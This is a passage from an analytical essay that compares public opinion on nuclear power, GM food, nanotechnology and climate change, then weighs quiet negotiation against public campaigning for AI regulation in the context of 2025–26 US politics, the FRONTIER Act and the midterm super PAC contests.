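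Some of the change also came before the accident. In October 1978, 56% of Americans opposed a nuclear plant in their own community and 35% accepted one, a sharp reversal of earlier results. The accident hardly changed these views. Local opposition to nuclear plants therefore grew while most people still wanted the country to build more of them. Similarly, opposition to local data centers grew in 2026 without a matching change in views of AI.

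Even after all this attention, many people had no firm opinion, so campaigners on both sides still had many people to try to persuade. When pollsters offered "haven't made up their mind yet" as an answer, about one in three people chose it. Across twelve questions that linked new plants to a statement about safety, opposition varied by 40 percentage points depending on how much reassurance the question contained. At one extreme, 67% to 75% approved of a pause on new plants until safety questions were answered, and at the other, 21% to 26% objected to new licenses if the government insisted on better safety standards.

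The same accident had different effects abroad. Resources' *The Accident Heard Around the World* found large increases in opposition in Canada and Sweden, very little change in Japan and West Germany, and if anything a decrease in France. The French had noticed the accident, since 76% thought it was at least serious. These surveys varied in wording and timing, so the comparison is rough, but the differences between countries are hard to explain by the accident alone.

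American opinion turned more decisively a few years later. IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support* describes work by the sociologist Eugene Rosa, who found that opposition to new plants grew strongly in the early 1980s and linked much of the change to the buildup of nuclear weapons in Europe. Bisconti Research offers another explanation in *Talking about Nuclear Power Plant Safety*. An energy crisis kept support up in 1979, but by 1982 energy was no longer pressing and people saw no need for more plants. The firm advises the nuclear industry on communication, which gives it a reason to play down the accident, but its account is compatible with Rosa's. Both suggest that opinion of a technology depends partly on events that have little to do with how it works.

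Opposition to nuclear power eventually declined. In 2019 Gallup found Americans evenly divided, with 49% on each side and a 23-point gap between the parties. In the *2025 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey* (Bisconti, 2025), 72% favored nuclear energy and only 6% strongly opposed it. The two polls worded their questions differently, so they can't show how fast support rose. Attention had faded too. *Nuclear Cognition* (2022), a review of 50 years of research, written for people who promote nuclear power, concludes that most Americans think about the subject only when a pollster asks about it.

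Supporters of nuclear power outnumbered opponents by three to one at about the time the industry began to decline. Orders for new American plants peaked at close to 50 a year in 1973–74 and then collapsed, according to a pro-nuclear history from the Hoover Institution. No new plants were ordered in the years after the accident, and Cohen and Lichter, in *Nuclear Power*, put much of the blame on activists, worried citizens and the media, who had taken influence away from experts. But most of the fall in orders came before the accident, which suggests that public opposition wasn't the main cause. It may have helped to prevent a recovery by making plants slower and more expensive to build.

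### Whether coverage alone raises opposition

In the early 1980s the sociologist Allan Mazur proposed that the amount of news coverage of a technology can turn people against it, even if the coverage is balanced. A report that quotes both a critic and a defender still gives the audience a reason to worry. The Los Angeles Times (1994) quoted him as saying that opposition "rises and falls with the volume of reporting". If he were right, advocates for AI safety would mainly need to keep the subject in the news, and replies from AI companies would help them.

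The Harris series fits the hypothesis well for 1979, since support fell twice when coverage rose and recovered twice when coverage declined. But coverage rises when something has gone wrong, so the polls can't separate the effect of more reports from the effect of the bad news in them. The hypothesis also fits the data poorly after 1979, because opposition grew while energy was falling off the public agenda.

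Mazur's evidence was indirect. He compared coverage with signs of public reaction such as the size of demonstrations and the number of threatening letters, which come from a small and unusual part of the public. Gutteling (2005), in *Mazur's hypothesis on technology controversy and media*, tested the hypothesis on biotechnology with data on both media content and public reactions, and found no support. One test on another technology doesn't refute the hypothesis for nuclear power, but by then others had been citing Mazur for two decades without adding data.

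The content of the coverage is a better explanation. In *Media Discourse and Public Opinion on Nuclear Power* (1989), Gamson and Modigliani traced how television news, newsmagazines, editorial cartoons and opinion columns had covered the subject since 1945. They sorted the material into "packages", each a central idea with its own images and catchphrases. One presented nuclear power as progress, and another as a route to energy independence. Critics used one package about unaccountable companies and officials, and another about a "runaway" technology that people had started and could no longer stop.

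The packages help explain why similar accidents drew such different reactions. Fermi 1, a reactor near Detroit, also partly melted down in 1966, when the progress package had almost no competition, and the accident attracted little attention. By 1979 environmental groups had spent years criticizing the industry, so journalists had other ways to tell the story of Three Mile Island. The dominant frames after that accident were public accountability and runaway technology, according to Big Think's *Going Nuclear*, and *Time* put the reactor on its cover with the words "Nuclear Nightmare".

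Gamson and Modigliani treated the media and public opinion as two parallel systems, in which people combine what they read with their own experience and with what friends tell them. Their study can't show how many minds a given package changed, but it suggests that years of work before an event can affect what people think the event means. An AI incident in 2026 reached an audience that already knew the story of a machine its makers can't control, whereas Fermi 1's neighbors had no such story in 1966.

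### GM food

GM food reached Europe and the United States at the same time, but they reacted differently. In 1996 American GM soybeans began arriving in European ports. Earlier that year, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe, the British government had admitted that "mad cow disease", or BSE, had probably spread to people. Early in 1997 the news was full of Dolly, the cloned sheep. European campaign groups opposed GM food loudly, and British newspapers joined in.

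The European Union's Eurobarometer surveys asked people whether GM food should be encouraged. The table gives the simple average for the 15 countries that were members in 1996, excluding people who had no opinion. It is calculated from the national figures in the European Commission's *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2010* (2010).

| Year | Average support for GM food |
|---|---|
| 1996 | 50% |
| 1999 | 39% |
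| 2002 | 42% |
| 2005 | 32% |
| 2010 | 28% |

Policy moved quickly. The EU stopped approving new GM crops in 1998 and didn't resume until 2004, while British supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their own products. The moratorium followed a fall in public support, but public knowledge barely changed in the same years. Eurobarometer interviewers read people a false statement, that ordinary tomatoes contain no genes while genetically modified ones do. About 35% correctly rejected it in both 1996 and 1999, and only about 41% did in 2005.

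Opposition to GM food didn't necessarily come from ignorance. A shopper who can't define a gene can still reasonably ask who benefits from a product and whether the officials who call it safe deserve trust. Gaskell, Bauer and colleagues (1999), in *Worlds apart?*, compared opinion in 1996–97 with press coverage and policy since 1984 to find out why Americans seemed so much less troubled than Europeans. Part of the reason was that Americans had much more confidence in their food regulators. *More than a Food Fight*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, reports that people in Britain had come to doubt all science connected with government or industry and found Greenpeace more believable than their own ministers.

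Americans weren't enthusiastic about GM food either. In a 2015 Pew survey, 37% of the public thought it was safe to eat, compared with 88% of members of a large scientific society. Yet GM crops had covered much of American farmland for years, and few voters made an issue of it. The Cultural Cognition Project points out that the subject doesn't divide Americans by ideology or religion, and argues that there is no meaningful public conflict over it. Europeans and Americans thus differed more in how much attention they paid to the issue than in the answers they gave when asked. People who tell pollsters they worry about AI may likewise not put pressure on government.

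Organized groups probably account for some of the difference. When the United States took the EU to the World Trade Organization over the moratorium in 2003, both sides could claim to speak for their citizens. *Seeds, food and trade wars* examined polls from both sides of the Atlantic and argues that the case had only a weak link to public opinion, and that interest groups with something to gain or lose were more likely to be driving it.

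Bans may also have turned people against GM food, since citizens may take a ban as a sign of danger. In 2010, support averaged 20% in the six EU countries with formal bans and 33% in the six that grew GM crops. But between 1996 and 2010, support fell by 31 points in Spain and 26 in Portugal, which both grew GM crops, compared with an average of 23 in the five countries with bans that have figures for both years. The gap in support between countries with bans and countries that grew GM crops already existed in 1996, so governments may have been following opinion more than leading it.

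Attention didn't make Europeans reject every use of genetics. Britain's index of optimism about biotechnology, which subtracts pessimists from optimists, fell from 26 in 1996 to 5 in 1999, then rose to 50 by 2005, while support for GM food was only 35%. In 2010, interviewers described two kinds of apple, both engineered to resist disease and need less pesticide. Among people with an opinion, 33% supported the apple with a gene from another species, such as a bacterium, and 55% supported the one with a gene from wild apples. Fourteen years into the dispute, many people who rejected GM food still supported a product that seemed more natural and had an obvious benefit.

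By 2010 only 18% of Europeans had never heard of GM food, and they worried about it less than the 55% who had talked about it or looked for information. Opposition has also lasted in some places. In Poland more than 60% opposed producing and distributing GM food in a 2016 survey cited in *The state of the ‘GMO’ debate*. *Public perception of plant gene technologies worldwide* reports that reluctance across Europe fell gradually, from 86% in 1999 to 66% in 2010 and 60% in 2019. The fall from 1999 to 2010 contradicts Eurobarometer's series on support, which also fell over those years, so the three figures probably come from different questions.

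### Nanotechnology

Nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules, seemed likely to become as controversial as GM food. A campaign group called for a moratorium, Michael Crichton wrote a bestselling novel about swarms of tiny machines that kill people, and newspapers warned of "grey goo", a runaway mass of self-copying robots. Scientists and officials wanted to avoid another such dispute, so they funded research on ethics and public attitudes before most products had reached the shops.

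The public never became alarmed about nanotechnology. Satterfield and colleagues (2009) combined 22 surveys from several countries and found that about half of respondents knew nothing about it. Three times as many people thought its benefits outweighed its risks as thought the opposite, and over 40% weren't sure. In a February 2010 survey, 55% of EU citizens had not heard of nanotechnology. Interviewers told respondents that it could improve sun cream and cleaning fluids, and that some scientists feared unknown effects on the body and the environment. Of those who then gave an opinion, 61% supported it, more than twice the share who supported GM food.

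Several things kept public attention to nanotechnology low, although no study has separated their effects. No accident held the public's attention for long. In 2006 about a hundred people in Germany reported breathing problems after using a bathroom spray called Magic Nano. This might have become the focusing event that campaigners expected, but tests found no nanoparticles in the spray. Nanotechnology products also gave buyers something they wanted, while GM crops mostly benefited farmers and seed companies. No major party or politician made opposition to nanotechnology part of their identity.

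The officials' precautions may also have helped, but there is no way to tell, because the polls would have looked the same if nobody was ever going to fear the technology.

Many people working in nanotechnology assumed that support would grow as the public learned more. Surveys seemed to support this, because people who knew about nanotechnology liked it better. On the European Commission's index of worry, which runs from −1.5 to 1.5, people who had never heard of nanotechnology scored 0.23, and those who had talked about it or looked it up scored −0.22. The Commission's report concluded that familiarity had a soothing effect.

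Dan Kahan and colleagues (2009), in *Cultural Cognition of the Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology*, tested this assumption with an experiment on about 1,850 Americans, most of whom had heard little or nothing about the subject. One group gave its opinion without reading anything. Everyone in the other group first read the same two short paragraphs, one on possible benefits and one on possible risks. People with opposite cultural values gave similar answers in the first group but disagreed in the second. Reading the paragraphs made those with individualist and hierarchical values more likely to think that the benefits outweighed the risks, and those with egalitarian and communal values less likely to.

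The experiment also offers another explanation for the surveys, which is that enthusiasm for technology in general makes people more likely to read about nanotechnology and so to know more about it. The Commission's report raises the same possibility for synthetic biology, where people who had heard of the field were also more optimistic about other technologies.

Kahan's experiment suggests that balanced information about AI could divide an audience even before politicians take a position. But the public did not split into two camps over nanotechnology in the following years, probably because most people never received the two paragraphs, or anything like them, from a source they cared about. It may take party leaders or campaigners to reproduce a laboratory division among the wider public.

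### Climate change

Climate change had the party leaders and campaigners that nanotechnology lacked. It first became major news in the United States in the hot summer of 1988, when the scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that warming had begun. Attention faded, then rose to a peak around 2007, the year after Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth*. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans who worried about global warming a great deal or a fair amount fell from 66% in 2008 to 52% in 2010, although the scientific evidence had not weakened.

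Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins (2012), in *Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change*, tried to explain these ups and downs. They combined 74 surveys into a quarterly index of public concern from 2002 to 2010, then tested it against five possible influences: extreme weather, access to scientific information, media coverage, politicians' statements and votes, and the efforts of advocacy groups for and against action.

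Weather extremes had no detectable effect on the national index, and scientific information had only a small one. Politics had the largest effect. Concern rose when Democrats in Congress spoke in favor of action and fell when Republicans voted against environmental bills. Media coverage also mattered, but it depended largely on what politicians were doing and on the state of the economy. The subject got less attention when the economy was weak, and the decline in concern after 2008 coincided with a deep recession.

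This limits what coverage can achieve by itself. If journalists write about climate change because politicians are fighting over it, more coverage will also carry more elite cues. But Brulle and colleagues had only about 36 quarters of data, and several influences changed at once, so their ranking of those influences is more reliable than their estimates of each effect's size. Politicians may also have spoken up because they sensed voters were already concerned.

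Concern about climate change fell despite accurate reporting in the largest newspapers, so the quality of the coverage wasn't the main problem. Physics Today's *Science and the media* describes a report in which Matthew Nisbet found that about nine in ten news and opinion articles in the New York Times, the Washington Post and CNN's website in 2009 and 2010 reflected the scientific consensus. He thought conservative outlets had little effect on attitudes because they mostly reinforced what their audience already believed. That seems to understate their effect, since reinforcement can keep people from changing their minds when the evidence changes.

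Democrats and Republicans moved apart on global warming over the same period. In Dunlap and McCright's analysis of Gallup polls, 52% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans thought in 1997 that its effects had already begun. By 2008 the figures were about 76% and 42%. Most of the change came from Democrats becoming more convinced, though the smaller decline among Republicans gets more notice. A warning can therefore convince much of the public and still leave the country too divided to pass a law.

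Even people who accept the danger of climate change seldom talk about it. In surveys by Yale University's climate communication program, about seven in ten Americans believe that global warming is happening, but about two-thirds say they rarely or never discuss it with family and friends. In the early 2020s, only about one in five knew that more than 90% of climate scientists agree that people are causing it. That was up from one in ten in the mid-2010s, but still low even though the subject had been in the news for over thirty years.

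Attention to climate change also changed opinion of other technologies. Between 2005 and 2010, the share of Europeans who expected nuclear power to improve their lives rose from 32% to 39%, and the share who expected no effect fell from 18% to 10%. The European Commission's report calls this a "Copenhagen effect", after the 2009 climate summit, and suggests that worry about carbon emissions made nuclear power look better. Worry about one risk can thus make another seem more acceptable. People who favor faster AI development hope for the same effect when they talk about disease or the race with China.

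### The search for a threshold

The table shows that attention and understanding developed separately in all four cases. It covers the United States for nuclear power and climate change, Europe for GM food, and both for nanotechnology.

| Risk | Did attention last? | Did understanding improve? | What happened to opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Low again by 2022 | More awareness, but no matching tests | Turned against new plants, later recovered |
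| GM food | Still widely discussed in 2010 | Slightly, 1996–2005 | Support fell by almost half |
| Nanotechnology | Never rose far | About half knew nothing in 2009–10 | Mildly favorable |
| Climate change | Faded and returned | From a low level to a slightly higher one | Parties moved apart |

If a critical mass existed, opinion should have moved slowly until opponents or believers reached a certain share, then quickly, and the change should have been hard to reverse. Eurobarometer has the best data for checking this, because 15 countries started at very different levels of support for GM food in 1996. If existing opposition led to more opposition, support should have collapsed where opponents were already strongest and held up where they were weakest. The table groups the countries by their starting point.

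| Countries | Support in 1996 | Support in 2010 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, Denmark, Sweden | 30% | 28% | −2 points |
| Britain, France, Germany, Greece, Italy, Luxembourg | 48% | 23% | −25 points |
| Belgium, Finland, Ireland, Netherlands, Portugal, Spain | 61% | 33% | −28 points |

Instead, opinion hardly moved in 14 years where opponents already had a large majority, and support fell most in countries where supporters had been about even or ahead. Some of this is a statistical effect, because countries with unusually high scores in one survey tend to score closer to the average in the next. Even so, nothing in the table looks like a cascade, and some changes reversed. In Ireland, support fell from 57% in 1996 to 45% in 1999, then returned to 57% in 2002.

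The American cases don't show a tipping point either. After Three Mile Island, 15% to 20% of people wanted to close every nuclear plant permanently, well above the 10% that the simplest model of committed minorities requires. But about as many strongly supported nuclear power. With groups of that size on both sides, the extended model allows a tipping point under few conditions, if any, and opinion did stay divided for years. On climate change, Yale's researchers sort Americans into six groups, from the "Alarmed" to the "Dismissive". The Alarmed grew from about 11% in 2014 to about 31% in 2019, passing both 10% and 25%. The rest of the country didn't follow, and in some later surveys the group had shrunk to about a quarter.

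Being alarmed is much weaker than the commitment in the models, so these figures don't refute them. The European surveys were also years apart, so they would have missed a sudden jump that soon reversed. A larger gap is that no pollster tracked the share of people who could discuss a risk competently, so a threshold in that share could exist without appearing in any of these series. But governments acted even though the share in Europe in 1998 was low enough that most of the public got the question about tomatoes wrong.

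### Where the comparison with AI fails

Utilities bought nuclear reactors and farmers bought GM soybean seeds, so hardly anyone chose these technologies for themselves, and in 2010 Europeans on balance saw no benefit in GM food. By contrast, most American adults had used AI in the past month by the summer of 2026, and many use it for work they value. That should make a broad rejection like Europe's less likely. But people can like a chatbot and oppose the next, more powerful system, just as Europeans accepted genetics in medicine but rejected it in food. Climate change is the closer precedent, because nearly everyone burns the fuel that causes it and a restriction would take away something they use every day.

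AI companies' warnings about their own technology have no real parallel in the earlier cases. Seed companies never said that their products might end human life, and Cohen and Lichter report that most nuclear experts still strongly supported nuclear power after 1979. People could usually identify a technology's defenders by looking at who profited from it, but this is unreliable when the heads of AI companies are calling for a slowdown.

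The cases also differ in what experts believe and how far they agree. Major scientific institutions agree that approved GM foods are as safe as other foods, and climate scientists agree that people are warming the planet, so better public understanding should have reduced fear of GM food and increased fear of climate change. Experts disagree about whether AI could escape human control, and the systems in dispute don't exist yet, so nobody can say in advance whether a better-informed public should be more or less afraid. A campaign to "educate" people about AI risk is therefore partly an attempt to persuade them of a disputed view.

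Nuclear reactors and GM crops changed slowly enough that public opinion could turn against them and recover over forty years while the technology stayed much the same. AI companies release new systems every few months, which leaves less time to correct too much or too little public concern. Americans could change their minds about nuclear power in 2025 and start building reactors again, but if the warnings about losing control of AI are right, a public that becomes convinced forty years late will be too late to act.

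## What wide public attention does to policy and to advocates

Most Americans tell pollsters they want stricter rules for AI, but a government can ignore a majority for years if few voters will punish it. Advocates who try to draw more public attention to AI risk hope to end that neglect. Some people who share their concern think public attention will produce worse laws than quiet negotiation would.

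### Why business does well when few people are watching

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. In a hostile takeover, a buyer gains control of a company against its managers' wishes by buying shares from the owners. Managers and workers can lose their jobs, but the public rarely follows the subject, and Culpepper observes that political parties and legislatures are largely absent from it.

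Organized managers therefore get to make the rules. A legislator who wanted to write her own would have to learn how share issues and voting rights work, and many of the people who could teach her work for the companies. Few voters would reward her for it, or notice if she accepted the managers' proposal. Culpepper attributes managers' influence to their lobbying capacity and legislators' deference, not to campaign donations.

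Culpepper contrasts this with the "noisy" politics of executive pay. Anyone can have an opinion about a huge bonus at a failing company. A politician can then gain votes by acting and lose them by deferring to managers, so the managers' expertise gives them less influence. Managers may still win, but they no longer have the advantage of being the only people who care.

Rules on auditing AI systems are as technical as takeover law, and AI companies know the most about their own products. But the companies don't all want the same rules. Anthropic, for example, has given millions of dollars to a group that campaigns for stricter ones.

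### How often policy follows opinion

In *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (1983), Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro compared 357 changes in American opinion between 1935 and 1979 with later policy. Policy moved in the same direction as opinion in 43% of cases, moved in the opposite direction in 22%, and didn't change in nearly all the rest. So when policy changed, it followed opinion about two-thirds of the time. The match was closest for large, lasting changes in opinion on salient issues.

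Paul Burstein reviewed 30 studies in *The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy* (2003). Opinion affected policy in about three-quarters of the tests, and the effect was stronger on more salient issues. He cautioned that the results might not apply to issues the studies didn't cover. Pollsters mostly ask about subjects already in the news, so the studies probably overstate how closely governments follow opinion on obscure issues.

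Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips (2012) estimated support for 39 policies in each US state. In a summary published by Good Authority, a political science site, they explain that policy was highly responsive to opinion but matched the majority's view only half the time. Both can be true if, for example, every state adopts a policy only once support reaches 65%. States with higher support are then more likely to have the policy, but those with support between 50% and 65% lack it even though most people there want it. Salience was among the largest influences on how often states did what the majority wanted.

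Later research found a similar gap. *Democratic deficit on salient issues* found that the gap had narrowed somewhat on seven salient health and immigration policies, and that states were more likely to follow the majority when it was large. Matsusaka (2024) studied laws that citizens challenged in public votes, which show what each district's majority wants. Legislators sided with their district's majority in 66% of 4,094 votes on 32 laws in nine states. Citizens mostly challenge laws that many people dislike, so legislators may side with the majority more often on ordinary laws.

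This research supports the view that salience makes governments more likely to do what the majority wants. But issues don't become salient at random, and politicians may raise a subject because they already plan to act on it. The studies also can't show whether the resulting laws work, so a state that passed an ineffective AI law would still count as following a majority that wanted regulation. In a student thesis, Persano argues that complex, technical policies follow opinion less than moral ones do. If that hypothesis is correct, attention will do less for rules on advanced AI than for a ban on chatbots that harm children.

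### The case for keeping some issues quiet

The AI policy commentator Anton Leicht argues in *Seductive Salience* (2026) that once an aspect of AI becomes salient, its politics have little to do with AI. If job losses from AI are in the news when unemployment rises, people will blame AI whatever the real cause. Support for a law then depends on whether politicians find AI useful for making their main point, and on how angry voters are about the underlying grievance. AI policy specialists can't control either, and neither is a good guide to how dangerous AI is.

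Leicht's example is Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who took up AI safety after advocates approached them. He thinks their wing of the Democratic Party would have turned against AI anyway, because opposing AI fits their broader case against large corporations. He considers the bill they proposed ineffective and expects its fate to depend more on what voters think of democratic socialism than on the technical arguments.

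Leicht accepts that some issues will become salient whatever advocates do, and that others, such as large-scale redistribution if AI eliminates many jobs, need public pressure to get through a legislature. For both, he recommends preparing good proposals before politicians need them. Advocates could persuade likely populists, for example, that raising corporate income tax across the board would be as popular as a tax on AI usage and would be better policy.

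He would settle other issues, including treaties and the regulation of the most advanced systems, out of public view, because a slightly wrong law could do more harm than good. He fears that heavy-handed rules would lead companies to use their best systems only internally, where the public has less influence over them. He suggests that both the AI industry and its critics use their political money to discourage politicians from campaigning on these subjects.

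Public concern about climate change fits his account of volatility, since it followed politicians and the economy more closely than it followed the weather. His advice on advanced AI depends more on his judgment of how much good a modest law can do.

Leicht acknowledges that people who expect disaster may reasonably accept more volatility. An example with invented figures illustrates why. Quiet negotiation is certain to produce an audit law, while a loud campaign has a 20% chance of producing a strict pause and otherwise achieves nothing. Someone who thinks the risk of catastrophe is 10%, and that audits would cut it to 6% and a pause to 1%, should prefer negotiation, which reduces the risk by 4 percentage points, compared with an average of 1.8 for the campaign. Someone who thinks the risk is 90%, and that audits would cut it to 88% and a pause to 20%, should prefer the campaign, which reduces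 the risk by an average of 14 points, compared with 2 for negotiation.

### The moratorium fights

In 2025 a budget bill in Congress included a federal moratorium that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

Leicht attributes such defeats to a coalition that agreed on almost nothing except opposing the moratorium. It ranged from artists in Nashville to people worried about extinction who appeared on the right-wing talk show *War Room*. They only had to dislike the moratorium or its champion, Senator Ted Cruz. They did not agree on what Congress should do instead when that question came up.

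Blocking a policy is easier than designing one because opponents can vote the same way for different reasons. A moratorium would fail 60 to 40 in the Senate if 20 senators opposed it to protect artists, 20 to protect children and 20 because they feared losing control of AI. But if each group would support only a bill on its own subject, no bill would get more than 20 votes. They could combine all three subjects in one bill, as legislators often do, but only if each group could accept the others' parts.

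President Trump then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to challenge them and barred states with "onerous" laws from some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House published a framework for a national law. None of these measures was a statute (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

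The most serious attempt at a compromise came from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their June draft would have overridden state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In July they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would require large developers to undergo independent audits, report serious incidents and assess catastrophic risks, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In return, states could not impose new duties on developers in the same areas.

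The bill is the best evidence for Leicht's view that the two parties can still write detailed rules together. They did so when few voters considered AI a priority. But Congress hadn't passed it by the election, so nobody knows whether the compromise would have held.

### Replies to the quiet approach

One objection, suggested by Culpepper's work, is that quiet bargaining favors whoever already has access. Leicht answers that AI safety differs from the old fights between small charities and the tobacco industry, because the groups that want regulation have money, good policy ideas and contacts in Washington. That may be true of safety organizations, but most workers and parents have no place in such negotiations.

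Others say advocates have already tried the quiet approach. Transformer argues that relying on a few well-connected experts to get AI regulated "behind closed doors" isn't working, and that industry lobbyists and populist politicians have filled the space those experts left. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First expects Congress to act one way or another and organized constituencies to shape the result. If so, advocates who stay quiet won't keep the issue out of public debate, and others will write the law without them.

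A further objection is that companies have no reason to compromise until they fear something worse. Suppose a quiet deal would cost the industry 10 units and remove any chance of a harsh law that would cost it 100. If the companies think the law has a 5% chance of passing, its expected cost is 5 units, and they should refuse the deal. If they think the chance is 25%, the expected cost rises to 25 units, and they should accept.

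Leicht largely agrees. He tells the industry that refusing to compromise will push advocates toward populists, and he wants both sides to use that prospect to reach a deal before the public gets involved. So his strategy depends on a threat he would prefer nobody to carry out. If every advocate followed his advice and companies knew it, the threat would be much weaker. He may be relying on less patient advocates to keep it credible.

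He also concedes that delaying attention delays the public's say, and writes that this troubles him. But he argues that elected representatives are entitled to try to solve a problem during their term and let voters judge the results afterward. He would give them at least until the run-up to the next presidential election. This argument works best for laws that a later Congress can repeal. It is much weaker if a company loses control of an AI system before voters have their say.

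### What passed while few voters were watching

States considered far more AI bills than Congress did. CCIA, a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 (about 12%) became law. The table shows what happened to three of the most disputed state measures in 2026, when AI was still a minor voting issue.

| Measure | Opposition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Utah's HB 286, on safety plans and incident reports | White House | Died in the state senate |
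| Colorado's AI Act of 2024 | Lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department | State replaced it with a weaker law in May |
| Connecticut's SB 5, a broad AI law | CCIA asked for a veto | Governor signed it |

Utah is closest to what Culpepper would predict. A House committee had passed the bill without dissent when the White House wrote to a senior senator in February and called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Legislators could side with the White House with little fear that voters would notice. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the bill, then won a primary against a sitting state senator with 69.5% of the vote, so opposing the administration on AI evidently didn't ruin him politically.

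Connecticut's law shows that an industry group can lose even without a national outcry. New York and California had also enacted laws on the most advanced AI systems by the end of 2025. As Leicht says, AI laws can pass without much public attention, but these cases can't show whether more attention would have saved Utah's bill or made it worse.

### Money and votes in the midterms

Two networks of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums but can't coordinate with candidates, fought over AI regulation in the midterms. Leading the Future wanted light federal rules that would override state laws, and its donors included the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which Anthropic backed, wanted stronger safeguards.

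Public First says it spent more than $63 million, and 10 of the 17 congressional candidates it supported won, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and at least 41 of its 48 candidates won. Its 85% success rate is weak evidence of influence, because it gave much of its money to candidates in safe seats. A separate tracker recorded $79 million in AI super PAC spending across 68 seats, which suggests the sources count different things.

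The largest contest was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*), so Leading the Future did not gain an obvious ally.

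Both networks then became more cautious. Shortly before the election, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The biggest exception was South Carolina, where groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points.

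These defeats don't prove that AI decided the election. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centers with helping Democrats win, but Democrats gained almost everywhere, including in races where AI played little part. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports a poll by the Republican firm Cygnal in which AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1%. CBS News found that most Republicans opposed a new data center in their area and still voted Republican.

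Some politicians changed their positions. Texas governor Greg Abbott had wanted his state to be the center of AI development, then announced that it would stop issuing permits for new data centers, though an advocacy group found that it was still issuing some. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that he lost to Gina Hinojosa, who called the pause one "in name only" and promised a moratorium. In Florida, Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor, but he came out in favor of state AI regulation that the group's funders opposed.

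Politicians can respond to an issue without proof that it decides votes. If most voters are on one side and changing position has few downsides, even a small chance of losing votes is reason enough. So public attention has some influence on policy well before AI becomes a top issue. But a politician who acts only to avoid criticism may do as little as possible, and Abbott's incomplete pause fits that pattern.

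Voters also had more chances to block data centers than to design AI policy. Mills reports that opponents of data centers won 40 local contests, 27 in which voters approved restrictions or statements of opposition and 13 in which they rejected measures that would have helped construction. None of these votes decided how companies should test an AI system.

*Quiet politics* (2011), a review of Culpepper's book, observes that businesses sometimes fail badly despite spending enormous sums. In Culpepper's account, an industry's influence over legislation comes mainly from expertise and access, so the failure of campaign money doesn't show that the AI industry has lost its influence. The industry will still have both expertise and access when committees discuss how to define an incident or what an audit should cover.

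### What has happened since the election

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, with at least 259 of 435 seats in the House and 56 of 100 in the Senate. They can open investigations and call company executives to testify. Most laws need 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to join them. Overriding a veto by Trump takes two-thirds of each house, so Democrats would need up to 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate. Opponents of regulation can block a bill with 41 senators, or with the president and a third of either house.

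Even Democrats haven't agreed on who should write the rules. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, declined in October to rule out a special House panel on AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that some incoming committee leaders then lobbied against one to protect their own authority. More than two dozen House members of both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and advise Congress when AI systems malfunction.

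The FRONTIER Act has become stricter. On November 19 Trahan released an outline of a new version that would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. These additions address one of the main technical worries about losing control of AI, so this doesn't look like the loss of precision that Leicht predicts.

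The new version could still have a harder time becoming law. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte hasn't signed on and that Trahan may go ahead without him. A stronger bill with only Democratic support would fail in the Senate. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a December 1 panel where Fiefia, a privacy advocate and the head of CCIA all wanted more oversight of AI but disagreed about how far a federal law should override the states. The same disagreement followed the moratorium vote 17 months earlier.

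Leicht's prediction that outside events will drive AI policy has better support. In November, a scandal involving the chief executive of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and suspected Chinese espionage prompted lawmakers of both parties to seek tighter limits on chip sales to China. The risks of the chips hadn't changed that month. Lawmakers already had at least four relevant bills to draw on, so the sudden attention went to proposals that others had prepared.

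In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone advises advocates to draft rules that can't pass today, so that they are ready when an incident raises political interest, and to keep making the case for AI safety in the meantime. Policy on jobs is less developed. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in the midterms, admitted afterwards that he didn't think there was "a robust policy response" to workers' fears.

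### What attention does to advocates

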